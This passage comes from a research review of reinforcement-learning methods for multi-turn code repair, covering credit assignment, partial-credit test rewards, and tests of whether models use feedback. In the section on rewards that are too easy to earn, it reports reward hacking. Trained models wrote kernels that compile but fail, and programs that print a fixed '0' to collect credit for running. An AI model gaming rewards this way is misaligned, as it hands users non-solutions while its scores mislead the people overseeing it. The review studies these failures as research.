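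| Problems | Attempts | Untrained | GRPO-MT | μCode | ReVeal | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| Easy | 5 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Medium | 1 | 45.3 | 47.9 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 51.1 |
| Medium | 5 | 61.7 | 60.6 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| Hard | 1 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Hard | 5 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 19.1 | 24.3 |

After five attempts, the method in *MURPHY* leads the next-best method by 4.4 points on medium problems and 4.2 on hard ones. The paper presents this as evidence that its credit rule helps most where repair matters most. But much of the method's improvement over the untrained model was already there on the first attempt. On medium problems, that improvement was 5.8 points after one attempt and 5.9 after five, while on hard problems it grew from 3.6 to 5.1.

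*MURPHY*'s model had fewer failures left to fix, and it repaired 34% of them on medium problems and 12% on hard ones, compared with 30% and 9% for the untrained model. μCode had the best first attempts on medium problems but repaired only 22% of its failures. *MURPHY*'s training seems to have improved repair, but it improved first attempts at least as much.

The systems around the models also differed. *MURPHY* tested every method except ReVeal with Reflexion, a loop in which the model reads the results of the visible tests and writes a diagnosis before trying again. ReVeal ran in its own loop, which relies on tests the model writes. μCode is designed to choose among several programs at each turn with a verifier, a step that Reflexion lacks. Training also took about 23 hours for ReVeal and 11 for *MURPHY* on the same eight processors. These results are useful for choosing among complete methods,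 but the difference between *MURPHY* and ReVeal or μCode can't be attributed to credit assignment.

*MURPHY*'s advantage over GRPO-MT holds up better. In two other repair loops on HumanEval, a pruned version of *MURPHY* led by 5.6 and 2.7 points with the 1.7B model. The advantage also persisted as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 problems, with average leads of 3.9 points on HumanEval and 5.1 on MBPP. On LiveCodeBench, the 1.7B model solved 45.4% of problems within three attempts after training with *MURPHY*, compared with 43.4% after μCode and 41.1% after GRPO-MT.

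### COBALT against methods that train on whole episodes

COBALT, which rewards each attempt for its own result, also compares favorably with other methods. Chen and colleagues compared its LiveCodeBench scores with those that Wang and colleagues had published for GRPO-MT and for their own method, VeRPO, which gives partial credit for tests passed. All of the models started from Qwen3 8B.

| Training | First attempt | After three rounds of feedback |
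|---|---|---|
| GRPO-MT | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| VeRPO | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| COBALT | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| Single-turn training, then COBALT | 28.0 | 34.6 |

COBALT has the lowest score before feedback and the highest after three rounds of it, a gain of 8.1 points. VeRPO gains 4.0 points and GRPO-MT gains 2.1. Taken at face value, this result contradicts the idea that a model needs rewards based on later success or the final outcome to learn repair.

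Chen and colleagues warn against reading the table that way. The methods used different training problems and optimization settings, so the differences, including those on the first attempt, are not a controlled estimate of COBALT's effect. Their evaluation also removed the sample tests from the problem statements, which may have made first attempts harder and the first round of feedback more valuable.

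COBALT takes an estimated 16.9 seconds per training example on four processors, compared with an estimated 26.7 seconds on eight for VeRPO. That is roughly 68 processor-seconds against 214, not counting the time COBALT needs to collect its episodes. COBALT may therefore suit a laboratory with little compute, even if its reward is no better than the alternatives.

*MURPHY*'s results favor crediting an attempt for later successes, and COBALT's favor rewarding each attempt only for its own result, but the two used different problems, models and repair loops. A fair test would give one model the same stored histories and the same number of programs to write, and change only whether an attempt's reward includes later results. The discount experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest, but it concerns writing fast kernels, where a slow but correct program often leads to a better one. Ignoring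 later results may do much less harm on short pass-or-fail problems.

### Which attempts to compare

The baseline also affects credit, since an attempt's advantage depends on what the algorithm compares it with. GRPO-MT compares whole episodes. Kevin's training compares all 64 attempts at a task. Liu and colleagues compare attempts at the same turn, and *MURPHY* and COBALT compare only attempts that share the same history.

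Suppose a model's failed first programs are equally often near misses, where 90% of repairs succeed, and dead ends, where 10% do. A shared baseline is 0.5, so every success gets +0.5 and every failure −0.5. With same-history baselines of 0.9 and 0.1, a success after a near miss gets only +0.1 and a failure −0.9, while a success after a dead end gets +0.9 and a failure −0.1. The same-history numbers describe the repairs much better because they account for how hard each repair was.

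Two works from 2026 criticize shared baselines for this reason. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) considers GRPO with the total reward of an episode as the score for every turn. It derives how far the resulting advantage at turn $t$ is from the true one, on average:

$$\text{Bias}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} r_i + V(s_t) - V(s_1).$$

The sum is credit for rewards the model earned before turn $t$. It is zero if the only reward comes at the end, or if the return counts only the current and later scores, as in Kevin's training. The rest of the formula is there because GRPO compares the attempt with the prospects at the start of the episode instead of those just before the attempt. In the example, this adds 0.4 to every repair of a near miss and subtracts 0.4 from every repair of a dead end.

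*RTPO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. An episode's advantage mixes the effect of one turn with the effects of earlier turns and luck in later ones. If all $G$ attempts in a group share the same state, the estimate is off only by a factor of $(G-1)/G$, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

But *ProCredit* (2026) argues that turns with different histories can share a baseline. A baseline is valid as long as it doesn't depend on what the model writes in the current episode, and the average of the other episodes doesn't, because the model writes them independently.

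These positions are compatible because the advantage of a single attempt can be wrong while the average update is right. Every term in the bias formula depends on the history before the attempt, not on the program the model writes next, so the error adds the same amount to the advantage of every program the model could write. This doesn't change the average update, because the programs' probabilities must add up to 1.

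This is only true on average. Kevin's training and GRPO-MT usually sample one program from each later history, so the pushes don't cancel within a single update. Clipping, which limits each update, also makes the cancellation inexact. A shared baseline therefore mainly adds noise, which more episodes reduce.

A bias remains if the average includes the attempt being scored. Liu and colleagues prove this by splitting the average into two parts. The other attempts have no effect on the expected update, but the attempt itself cancels $1/N$ of its own signal. Removing it from the average gave better kernels at every turn and steadier training, while ordinary GRPO stopped improving after about 200 steps. But a correction of about 6% amounts to a small change in the learning rate. Larger corrections on turns with few valid episodes and chance variation between runs may each explain part of the difference.

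A drawback of same-history groups is that separate episodes rarely pass through exactly the same history when an agent takes many small steps. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds few such matches, and the resulting groups are usually small. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exact matching gave no signal for 33.7% of steps in WebShop, a simulated online store, and 44.5% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Each of these steps either had no match or had matches that all ended in the same outcome.

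*MURPHY* and COBALT avoid the first of these problems by writing 8 or 16 programs from each history they use. This is practical when each action is a complete program and the state is just a conversation that software can copy. It would be harder for an agent that has already changed a large codebase, because the software would have to restore the files before every new branch.

The baseline also affects which credit rule an algorithm needs. *ProCredit* points out that when an algorithm compares attempts from the same state, the current turn gets no credit for having started in a good state. Earlier turns must get that credit in their own groups. *MURPHY* gives it to them but COBALT doesn't, so under COBALT no attempt gets credit for leading to nearly correct code rather than code that later turns can't fix.

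### Taking credit from the feedback itself

All these rules reduce test results to a number before dividing the credit. Self-distillation, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, instead uses the text of the feedback to decide which parts of a program deserve credit. If $f$ is the feedback, the advantage of token $y_k$ is

$$A_k = \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, f, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

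where $y_{<k}$ is the program so far. If the feedback doubles a token's probability, its advantage is about +0.69, and if the feedback halves it, −0.69. A wrong boundary in a loop can then get a negative advantage while the rest of the program gets almost none.

The feedback behind their LiveCodeBench result contained more than error messages. When another attempt in the group had solved the problem, the context included that correct program too. They tested the ingredients separately, training for 60 steps:

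| Added to the model's context | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9 |
| A correct program from the same group | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed program | 44.5 |

Test output alone didn't beat GRPO's final score of 41.2%, though the GRPO model may have trained for longer. Adding test output to a correct program did raise accuracy by 5.7 points. Including the failed program made the model stick too closely to its original attempt.

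Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the token advantages into one number per program. This version still beat GRPO, so part of the gain came from the information in the context and part from crediting tokens individually. The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. It gave only small gains on the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

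The models were trained on the benchmark's own 131 problems, using half of each problem's tests, and then evaluated on the same problems with the full set of tests. These accuracy figures therefore don't measure performance on new problems, and they aren't comparable with the scores in the earlier LiveCodeBench tables. The comparison between methods is still fair because GRPO had the same advantage.

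With self-distillation, a model can also learn before its first success, when a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on nine very hard problems, updating the model separately for each one. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. One problem was solved only by self-distillation, after 321 attempts.

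The method mainly trains first attempts, because the updated model learns to write the program without seeing the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the same aim but uses a different procedure. The model writes a second attempt after reading a critique, then learns to produce that improved answer from the original prompt alone. Neither method directly rewards a program for being easy to repair.

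Results elsewhere are less encouraging. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied self-distillation to GPU kernels with a 120-billion-parameter model. The model scored 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The three runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so this is weak evidence that feedback hurts, but it shows no benefit. The task's rewards already measured speed as well as correctness, which may have left less for the feedback to add.

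In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix compilation errors over many steps. Two forms of self-distillation that put hints about the correct repair in the context did worse than GRPO. One made the agent finish too early, and the other made it worse at using its tools. The researchers argue that the few important decisions get lost among the many routine tokens in a long episode.

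Giving each step its own weight worked better. A stronger model graded the steps, and training scaled up the updates for useful steps in good episodes and for poor steps in bad ones. Accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average episode fell from 23.5 steps to 17.0. Both runs continued from the same checkpoint, so this is good evidence that uneven credit within an episode can help. But the grader could see the correct repair, so the method also added information that test results don't provide.

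Self-distillation can be greedy in the same way as an own-result reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that the usual update improves each choice in the situations the model has reached, but ignores how earlier choices determine which situations the model reaches. In a two-step problem constructed for the proof, this update settles on an expected reward of 1/3, while an update that accounts for the whole sequence reaches 2/5. The example shows that this shortfall is possible, but not how often it occurs in programming.

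## Whether partly passed tests make a good reward

Scoring every attempt doesn't help if every score is zero, so the usual remedy is to give partial credit for the tests a program passes. To measure how much a pass-or-fail reward wastes, Wang and colleagues, who released VeRPO in January 2026, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 7,436 competition problems. They ran a group of ten episodes on each problem, with up to four attempts per episode. In 60 to 70% of the groups, all ten episodes got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The problems have 104 tests each on average, so a finer reward was available without extra computation.

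The simplest finer reward is the pass rate, the share of tests a program passes. Using it made uniform groups much rarer, but the trained model solved only 29.41% of a set of problems from the competition site Codeforces, compared with 31.61% after training with the pass-or-fail reward.

### Easy tests outnumber hard ones

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the mix of tests. Before training, most tests for a typical problem were already easy for the model, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed each one. In TACO, the source of their training problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for 53% of the problems.

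Suppose a problem has nine tests that 90% of programs pass and one that 10% pass. If test $j$ has weight $w_j$ and a share $\rho_j$ of the group's programs pass it, the average reward in the group is

$$\bar r = \sum_j w_j \rho_j.$$

With equal weights of 0.1, this baseline is $0.1 \times (9 \times 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82$. A program that passes only the nine easy tests scores 0.9, so training makes it more likely. A program that passes the hard test and seven easy ones scores 0.8, so training makes it less likely, even though only one program in ten passes the hard test.

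The gap of 0.1 between the two programs exists because the two extra easy tests count for twice as much as the one hard test, so the weights need to change. Wang and colleagues call this a bias in the baseline, because the easy tests supply nearly all of the 0.82. But the baseline is the same for both programs, so changing it could change the signs of their advantages but not the gap between them.

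### How VeRPO weights the tests

VeRPO gives each test the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)}, \qquad \hat N(\rho_j) = \sum_{k} \exp\left(-\frac{(\rho_j - \rho_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator favors tests that few programs pass. With $\alpha = 2$, a test that nobody passes has about seven times the weight of one that everybody passes. The denominator counts the tests of similar difficulty, with $\sigma$ setting how similar they must be. Nine equally easy tests therefore share the weight of one easy test. The algorithm recalculates the weights for every group, so a test loses weight as the model masters it.

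The table applies these weights to the example, with $\sigma$ set to half the standard deviation of the pass rates, as in Wang and colleagues' examples.

| Reward | Nine easy tests | Hard test and seven easy | All ten tests | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Difficulty weights only | 1.49 | 1.98 | 2.31 | 1.42 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

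Weighting tests by difficulty reverses the order of the two failed programs here, but it stops working when there are many more easy tests. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. With difficulty weights alone, a program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones gets 13.5, while one that passes 50 easy and 5 hard ones gets 10.9. Dividing each test's weight by the number of similar tests changes these rewards to about 0.14 and 0.41.

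The new weights also have a weakness, because they give little reward for passing easy tests. In the ten-test example, a correct program earns only 0.04 more than one that still fails two easy tests. A program that passes the hard test by luck and fails everything else would earn 0.82, about five times as much as one that passes only the nine easy tests.

VeRPO therefore adds a reward for the whole episode, which is $0.95^n$ if the episode succeeds on attempt $n$ and 0 if it never does. The reward is 0.95 for success on the first attempt and 0.81 on the fourth, which encourages the model to finish early. The algorithm computes one advantage by comparing the episode with the other episodes in its group and another by comparing each attempt with all the attempts in the group, then adds the two.

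VeRPO therefore mixes an own-result reward with a final-outcome reward. Its per-turn term ignores later attempts, for reasons similar to those behind one-step recoverability, but its episode term can still give failed attempts credit for a later success.

### Which parts of VeRPO helped

Wang and colleagues trained versions with parts of the reward removed or simplified. All scores are percentages of problems solved within four attempts.

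| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| VeRPO in full | 40.44 | 33.07 |
| Without the episode term | 37.62 | 31.14 |
| Without the per-turn term | 34.68 | 30.64 |
| Raw pass rates plus the episode term | 35.75 | 32.00 |
| Difficulty weights plus the episode term | 35.11 | 30.57 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 35.23 | 30.28 |
| Raw pass rates alone | 29.41 | 29.64 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 31.61 | 30.50 |

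On Codeforces, VeRPO beat GRPO by 8.8 points, but partial credit explains only part of that gain. The version without the per-turn term gives no partial credit and still beat GRPO by 3.1 points, perhaps because it favors early success. Adding raw pass rates to that version gained only 1.1 points, and adding difficulty weights gained 0.4. Adding the full weights gained 5.8, and most of that seems to have come from the correction for the number of similar tests.

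According to the text accompanying these results, raw pass rates alone and difficulty weights alone both did worse than GRPO. That is true of difficulty weights on LiveCodeBench, but on Codeforces they beat GRPO by 3.6 points.

The evidence for the density correction is also weaker outside Codeforces. On LiveCodeBench, VeRPO beat the combination of raw pass rates and the episode term by only 1.1 points. Across all the benchmarks, it beat GRPO by an average of 3.1 points with several attempts, and 1.3 points when the model trained and tested with a single attempt.

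### Pass rates against pass-or-fail rewards

Other researchers have compared the two rewards using single attempts, so there was no credit to divide between turns. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models with GRPO, and one of them also with a related algorithm, changing only the reward. On the model they studied most closely, pass rates sped up progress early in training, but the lead faded. By the end, for 97% of the training problems, either both versions of that model could solve the problem or neither could.

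Results elsewhere are mixed. The table gives LiveCodeBench scores, which are comparable only within a row because the works used different problems and settings.

| Work | Model | Pass or fail | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B | 33.5 | 33.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, up to four attempts | 30.5 | 29.6 |

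*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, reports a similar result for a 24-billion-parameter model. With pass rates as the reward, training discarded a third as much data because of rewards that didn't vary, but the final LiveCodeBench score was 2% lower.

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) rewards an 8-billion-parameter model for the share of tests its programs pass, arguing that a program that fails only on corner cases still provides a useful training signal. The clearest evidence for partial credit comes from *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on repairing its own earlier programs. The model scored 55.4% with a pass-or-fail reward and 59.9% with partial credit.

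Fu and colleagues' favored reward counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total and squares the result. Passing the first half of the tests and failing the next earns 0.25, and going from 90% to 100% adds 0.19, compared with 0.10 without squaring. This version reached 61.6%. Squaring makes the last few tests worth more, much as VeRPO's weights do for hard tests. However, the reward depends on the order in which the tests run.

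The pass-or-fail run in this comparison barely improved on the 55.2% the model scored before training. Partial credit may therefore help most when a pass-or-fail reward gives almost no signal, and add little when the model already solves enough problems to learn from. This would also fit the early lead Li and colleagues saw, but none of these works tests it directly.

Partial credit may also have a drawback that single-attempt scores don't show. In all four of Li and colleagues' comparisons, the model trained on pass rates was 1.7 to 2.3 points less likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 tries.

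### More tests passed can mean further from correct

Li and colleagues also investigated why a more frequent reward didn't help. They chose 392 problems on which all of the model's programs had failed and got a correct program for each from a stronger model. They then made one small training update using pass rates and checked whether the correct program had become more likely. On average its probability barely changed, because increases from some failed programs mostly canceled decreases from others.

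In one example problem, a program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. A program that relied on dividing enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another took a more promising approach but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. A pass-rate reward gives the slow program a higher score, although the other one needs less work to fix.

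To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs into those a small fix might correct and those with the wrong approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. In 36.5% of these, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, training would have reinforced at least one wrong approach while discouraging at least one fixable program. With a different model as the judge, that figure fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the prompt, so the conflict is common but its rate is uncertain.

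The judge compared every failed program with a single correct one, so it could have marked down a valid alternative approach. It also treated slow programs as having the wrong approach, which makes less sense when the model gets another attempt. In the remainder problem, a slow but correct program came just before the solution. Pass rates may be misleading for repair attempts too, but single-attempt experiments can't show how often.

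### Rewards that are too easy to earn

Some designers also reward a program for compiling or running, so it can earn some reward even if it passes no tests. When Baronio and colleagues tried this with Kevin, the model began to produce kernels that compiled but didn't work.

*Agnostics* (2025) measured the damage in a similar case by training Qwen3 4B to write programs in Lua, a language it wrote less well than Python. A correct program earned a reward of 1, and in two extra runs a program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model solved 24.8% of held-out Codeforces problems without the partial reward, and 13.3% and 15.6% in the two runs with it. In those two runs, it often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

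Printing "0" was a sensible way to earn reward on hard problems. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 5% of the time, runs with a wrong answer 55% of the time, and crashes otherwise. Its expected reward is $0.05 + 0.55 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, while printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. The model gets more reward by giving up, and then it no longer produces the occasional correct program it could learn from.

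*MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains several models to work as a team, still uses such a reward. It scores the programmer model with weights of 0.1 for code that builds, 0.1 for code that runs and 0.8 for the share of tests passed. A program that does nothing useful can get 0.2, but passing some of the tests raises the score, so the model has less incentive to stop there.

A learned reward model can also give frequent feedback. Wang and colleagues tested one with 7 billion parameters that scores each program's quality. With single attempts, it did slightly worse on average than the pass-or-fail reward. With several attempts, training collapsed after about 190 steps. They suggest that the model in training started writing programs unlike those the reward model had been trained to score, which made the scores misleading. They tested only one reward model, so a better one, or one updated during training,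 might have avoided the collapse.

### What a per-turn reward needs besides frequency

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends using intermediate rewards only to supplement the final tests and keeping them aligned with those tests. For repair, this means an attempt's reward should rise as the program gets closer to correct, and a correct program should receive a clearly higher reward than any the model can get without trying to solve the problem. Even frequent rewards based on real test results can fail to meet these conditions.

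The one-update check by Li and colleagues could test a new reward before a laboratory pays for a full training run. If rewarding a group of failed programs doesn't make a known correct program more likely, the extra signal probably isn't very useful. They applied the check to raw pass rates and pass-or-fail rewards but not to weights like VeRPO's, so it is unclear whether VeRPO works because it identifies the failures closest to a solution or for some other reason.

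## Whether trained models use test results or just try again

Any of the rewards described so far can raise the success rate of later attempts without teaching a model to use test results. Training can also improve each attempt independently of the feedback. In *targeted repair*, a new attempt succeeds because of the content of the feedback. In *resampling*, a new attempt would have been as likely to succeed without that content.

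If a model only resamples, a user can get the same benefit by generating several programs in parallel, which is faster and avoids a long history. Resampling also weakens the case for later-success credit, because a failed program that exposes an edge case deserves credit only if the model then uses what the test exposed.

### Telling repair from resampling

Suppose a program has just failed. Let $p_{\text{fresh}}$ be the chance that the next program is correct if the model sees only the problem. Let $p_{\text{blank}}$ be the chance if it also sees the failed program and a bare notice that it failed, and $p_{\text{true}}$ the chance if it sees the full test results as well. The total benefit of the repair loop then has two parts:

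$$p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{fresh}} = (p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{blank}}) + (p_{\text{blank}} - p_{\text{fresh}}).$$

The first part, targeted repair, is the effect of the feedback's content. The second is the effect of seeing the failed program. This effect is positive if the model finds the bug by rereading its code or avoids an approach that already failed, and negative if seeing the old code makes the model repeat the same mistake.

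All three chances have to be measured on the same failed problems, because the problems that remain after a first attempt are harder than average. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its first attempts succeed 45% of the time. But nine of every eleven failures come from the harder half, so a fresh try at a failed problem succeeds only about 23% of the time. A repair rate of 30% is therefore better than resampling, even though it is lower than the first-attempt rate.

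The most common test compares repair with independent sampling, giving both the same number of samples. This measures the total benefit of repair, but not how much of it comes from the feedback. Repair may do better just because the model sees its old code and writes something different, without using the feedback. It may also do worse even though the model uses the feedback, if the old code keeps the model on a bad approach. The result also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a low temperature, independently sampled programs can be nearly identical, which puts sampling at a disadvantage.

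Another test replaces the feedback with false feedback or removes it, with the same model and number of attempts. False feedback can mislead the model, so a drop in the score may overstate how much true feedback helps. Removing the feedback text avoids this problem, but it isolates the effect of the text only if the loop still stops when a program passes. Otherwise the model also loses the information that its last program failed.

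A third test measures how similar successive programs are. This helps describe a model's behavior but can't show on its own whether the model used the feedback. A small edit could be a precise fix or trial and error, and a large edit could be a fresh guess or the right response to the feedback, as in the remainder problem, where the timeout meant that the program needed a new method.

### Repair without special training

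Repair had a weak record when Gehring and colleagues developed RLEF. They report that Olausson and colleagues found in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2024) that independent sampling was competitive with repairing faulty code, that only large models gave useful feedback on errors, and that several rounds of repair didn't work well. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues found that independent sampling beat two repair systems at equal budgets. One was Reflexion, the loop later used to test *MURPHY*, and the other was LDB, which shows the model intermediate values from a debugger.

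In October 2024, an overlapping group at Meta (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues) compared repair loops with independent attempts in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* Existing models wrote three programs per CodeContests problem under each method, and the public tests helped choose which program to submit. At a temperature of 1.0, the repair loop changed the scores of four Llama models by between −0.7 and +0.5 points relative to independent attempts. At 0.2, it raised the score of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 32.9% to 35.4% but lowered GPT-4o's from 27.6% to 23.1%.

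They also varied the amount of detail in the feedback. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two Llama 3.1 models solved with three programs.

| Feedback | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (three independent programs) | 11.9 | 27.3 |
| Pass or fail only | 10.9 | 28.8 |
| Failed tests | 10.9 | 29.5 |
| Failed and passed tests | 10.7 | 29.5 |
| Debugger values (LDB) | 9.9 | 26.5 |

Telling the 70B model only that its program had failed produced 1.5 of the 2.2 points gained. Adding the details of the failed tests produced the other 0.7, or about one problem out of 165. For the 8B model, every kind of feedback did worse than independent sampling, and the most detailed kind did worst.

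More detailed feedback also made the next program more similar to the last one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this hurts on competition problems because the models mostly fail from not knowing how to solve the problem, so patching a wrong approach wastes an attempt. Detailed feedback probably also helps little because public tests usually appear in the problem statement. The model has already seen the input and the expected output, so the feedback adds only what its own program did.

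Repair did better when the prompt asked the model to reason after a failure. With the best such prompts, GPT-4o solved 31.5% of problems, compared with 29.0% for the best independent sampling, and the 405B model solved 40.1%, compared with 32.9%. These runs generated the same number of programs but used more text per program.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the 70B model to imitate successful episodes produced with those prompts, after removing the prompts. At a temperature of 1.0, its score rose from 24.1% to 26.2% with three independent programs and from 24.1% to 29.7% in the repair loop. Successive programs in the loop became less similar because the model started over more often, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to this change.

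### RLEF at equal budgets

As described earlier, RLEF made the repair loop much better than independent sampling on CodeContests. The table extends the comparison to two sets of short Python exercises and shows how many points the repair loop gained over three independent programs, before and after RLEF. The calculations use the scores that Gehring and colleagues report at a temperature of 0.2.

| Model | CodeContests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
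|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | −1.3 | −1.4 | +2.2 |
| 8B after training | +6.3 | +2.0 | +6.1 |
| 70B before training | +1.2 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| 70B after training | +9.8 | +1.8 | +4.6 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | −1.0 | −2.1 | +2.9 |

The skill transferred unevenly to HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On HumanEval+, the 70B model improved by 5.4 points both in the repair loop and with independent programs, so the advantage of feedback didn't change. On MBPP+, the advantage grew by 1.3 points for the 70B model and by 3.9 for the 8B model.

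Repair's advantage over independent sampling grew for the 8B model partly because independent sampling got worse, dropping 2.1 points on CodeContests and 1.3 on MBPP+. The loss of variety after reinforcement learning may have contributed, since it matters most at a low temperature. But both trained models also did better with episodes of three, five or ten turns than with independent programs at a temperature of 1.0 and with larger budgets, so the low temperature doesn't fully explain the advantage. Five turns worked best. Before training, the 8B model had mostly done best with independent programs.

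Gehring and colleagues also examined 5,640 episodes, 20 for each validation and test problem. The trained models gave fewer wrong answers on the first attempt but ran out of time more often. They recovered from every type of error more often than the untrained models. They also made larger changes between attempts, whereas the untrained models often submitted the same program again after receiving a message identifying the error. Resubmitting an identical program wastes an attempt, so avoiding repeats is enough to improve a score. The larger changes are therefore as consistent with resampling as with targeted repair.

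### What happened with unrelated feedback

To test whether the trained models use test results or just try again, Gehring and colleagues showed them errors from a different problem. They produced these errors by running an incorrect program for that problem on its public tests. The episode still ended when the model's own program passed the real public tests, so the feedback still correctly indicated that each earlier program had failed, and only the explanation was wrong.

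The models repaired far fewer errors with unrelated feedback. Pass@1, here the chance that a single episode ends in a correct program, was clearly lower than with true feedback, and the gap grew as the turn limit increased. With true feedback, Pass@1 kept rising with more turns. The model, the problems and the stopping rule were the same in both conditions, and a model that only resampled would have done equally well in both, so the content of the feedback must have affected the repairs.

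Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten episodes succeeds, fell only slightly without useful feedback. The models could therefore still find most of the correct programs by resampling, which means trying a series of different solutions. True feedback made them succeed more reliably, but it let them solve few additional problems.

Pass@10 would have changed less than pass@1 in any case, because ten episodes often include at least one success even with false feedback. If an episode solves a problem 40% of the time with true feedback and 25% of the time with false feedback, pass@1 falls by 15 points, but pass@10 falls only five points, from 99.4% to 94.4%. Problems that the model rarely solves would show the difference more clearly.

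The size of the drop in pass@1 is also hard to interpret. An error message about another problem can mislead the model, so the drop combines the loss of true feedback with any harm from the wrong message. Telling the model only that its code had failed would have been a better comparison for measuring the value of true feedback.

### Training without feedback

Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model without showing it any test results. After each program, they only prompted it to try again. This model solved 12.2% of validation problems and 10.9% of test problems, compared with 17.2% and 16.0% for the RLEF model.

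This run also removed early stopping, so the feedback text alone doesn't explain the gap. The model always wrote three programs, and the reward depended on the third. If the model solved the problem on its first attempt, it had to keep the solution correct through two more attempts without knowing that it was right. If it broke a correct program 10% of the time at each step, it would lose 19% of its first-attempt successes.

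The comparison does show that extra attempts help little when the model knows nothing about the results. Single-turn reinforcement learning reached 10.2% on the validation problems and 10.9% on the test problems. Training with two blind retries added two points to the validation score and nothing to the test score. To isolate the effect of the error messages' text, a training run would have to keep early stopping but replace each message with a bare notice of failure.

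Adding feedback from private tests didn't always help either. It raised the trained 70B model's validation score but lowered the 8B model's test score. On the test problems, the 70B model reached 41.2% with this feedback, a gain of 3.2 or 1.1 points depending on which of its two reported scores is the baseline. If the loop also continued until a program passed the private tests, some of the gain came from additional attempts, because a program that passed the public tests but failed a private one would have received another try.

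### Serial and parallel attempts in Kevin

Baronio and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPU kernels, with a much larger budget of 128 kernels per task. They divided these into 128 single attempts, 32 episodes of four attempts, or 16 episodes of eight. The table gives the average speedup of the fastest correct kernel and, in parentheses, the percentage of tasks with at least one correct kernel.

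| Model | 128 × 1 attempt | 32 × 4 attempts | 16 × 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 0.42x (54%) | 0.47x (52%) | 0.53x (57%) |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 0.70x (73%) | 0.81x (79%) | 0.85x (82%) |
| Kevin | 0.65x (76%) | 1.02x (83%) | 1.10x (82%) |

Longer episodes gave faster kernels for all three models, including QwQ-32B, which had no kernel training. But Kevin gained 0.45 when moving from single attempts to episodes of eight, compared with 0.15 for the single-turn model and 0.11 for QwQ-32B. Kevin's kernels were slower than the single-turn model's when attempts were independent. Together, these results are good evidence that training over several turns taught Kevin something specific to later attempts.

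It's less clear that Kevin learned to use the measurements. A later attempt can start from a kernel that already works and add one optimization, while an independent attempt has to get everything right at once. A model could benefit from that head start by reading its old code, even if it ignored the reported timings. The serial advantage could then come from $p_{\text{blank}}$ being much higher than $p_{\text{fresh}}$. Showing Kevin its earlier kernels with unrelated timings and errors would help separate the benefit of seeing old code from the benefit of using the measurements.

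### Feedback that clarifies the task

The studies from 2026 mostly test models that the researchers didn't train. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring all three parts of the comparison in *Seq@K*. They gave four models up to five attempts at short Python exercises in which a harder function builds on a simpler one. The models' developers may have trained them on repair, so these results may not show how models perform without such training. The table gives the percentage of exercises solved.

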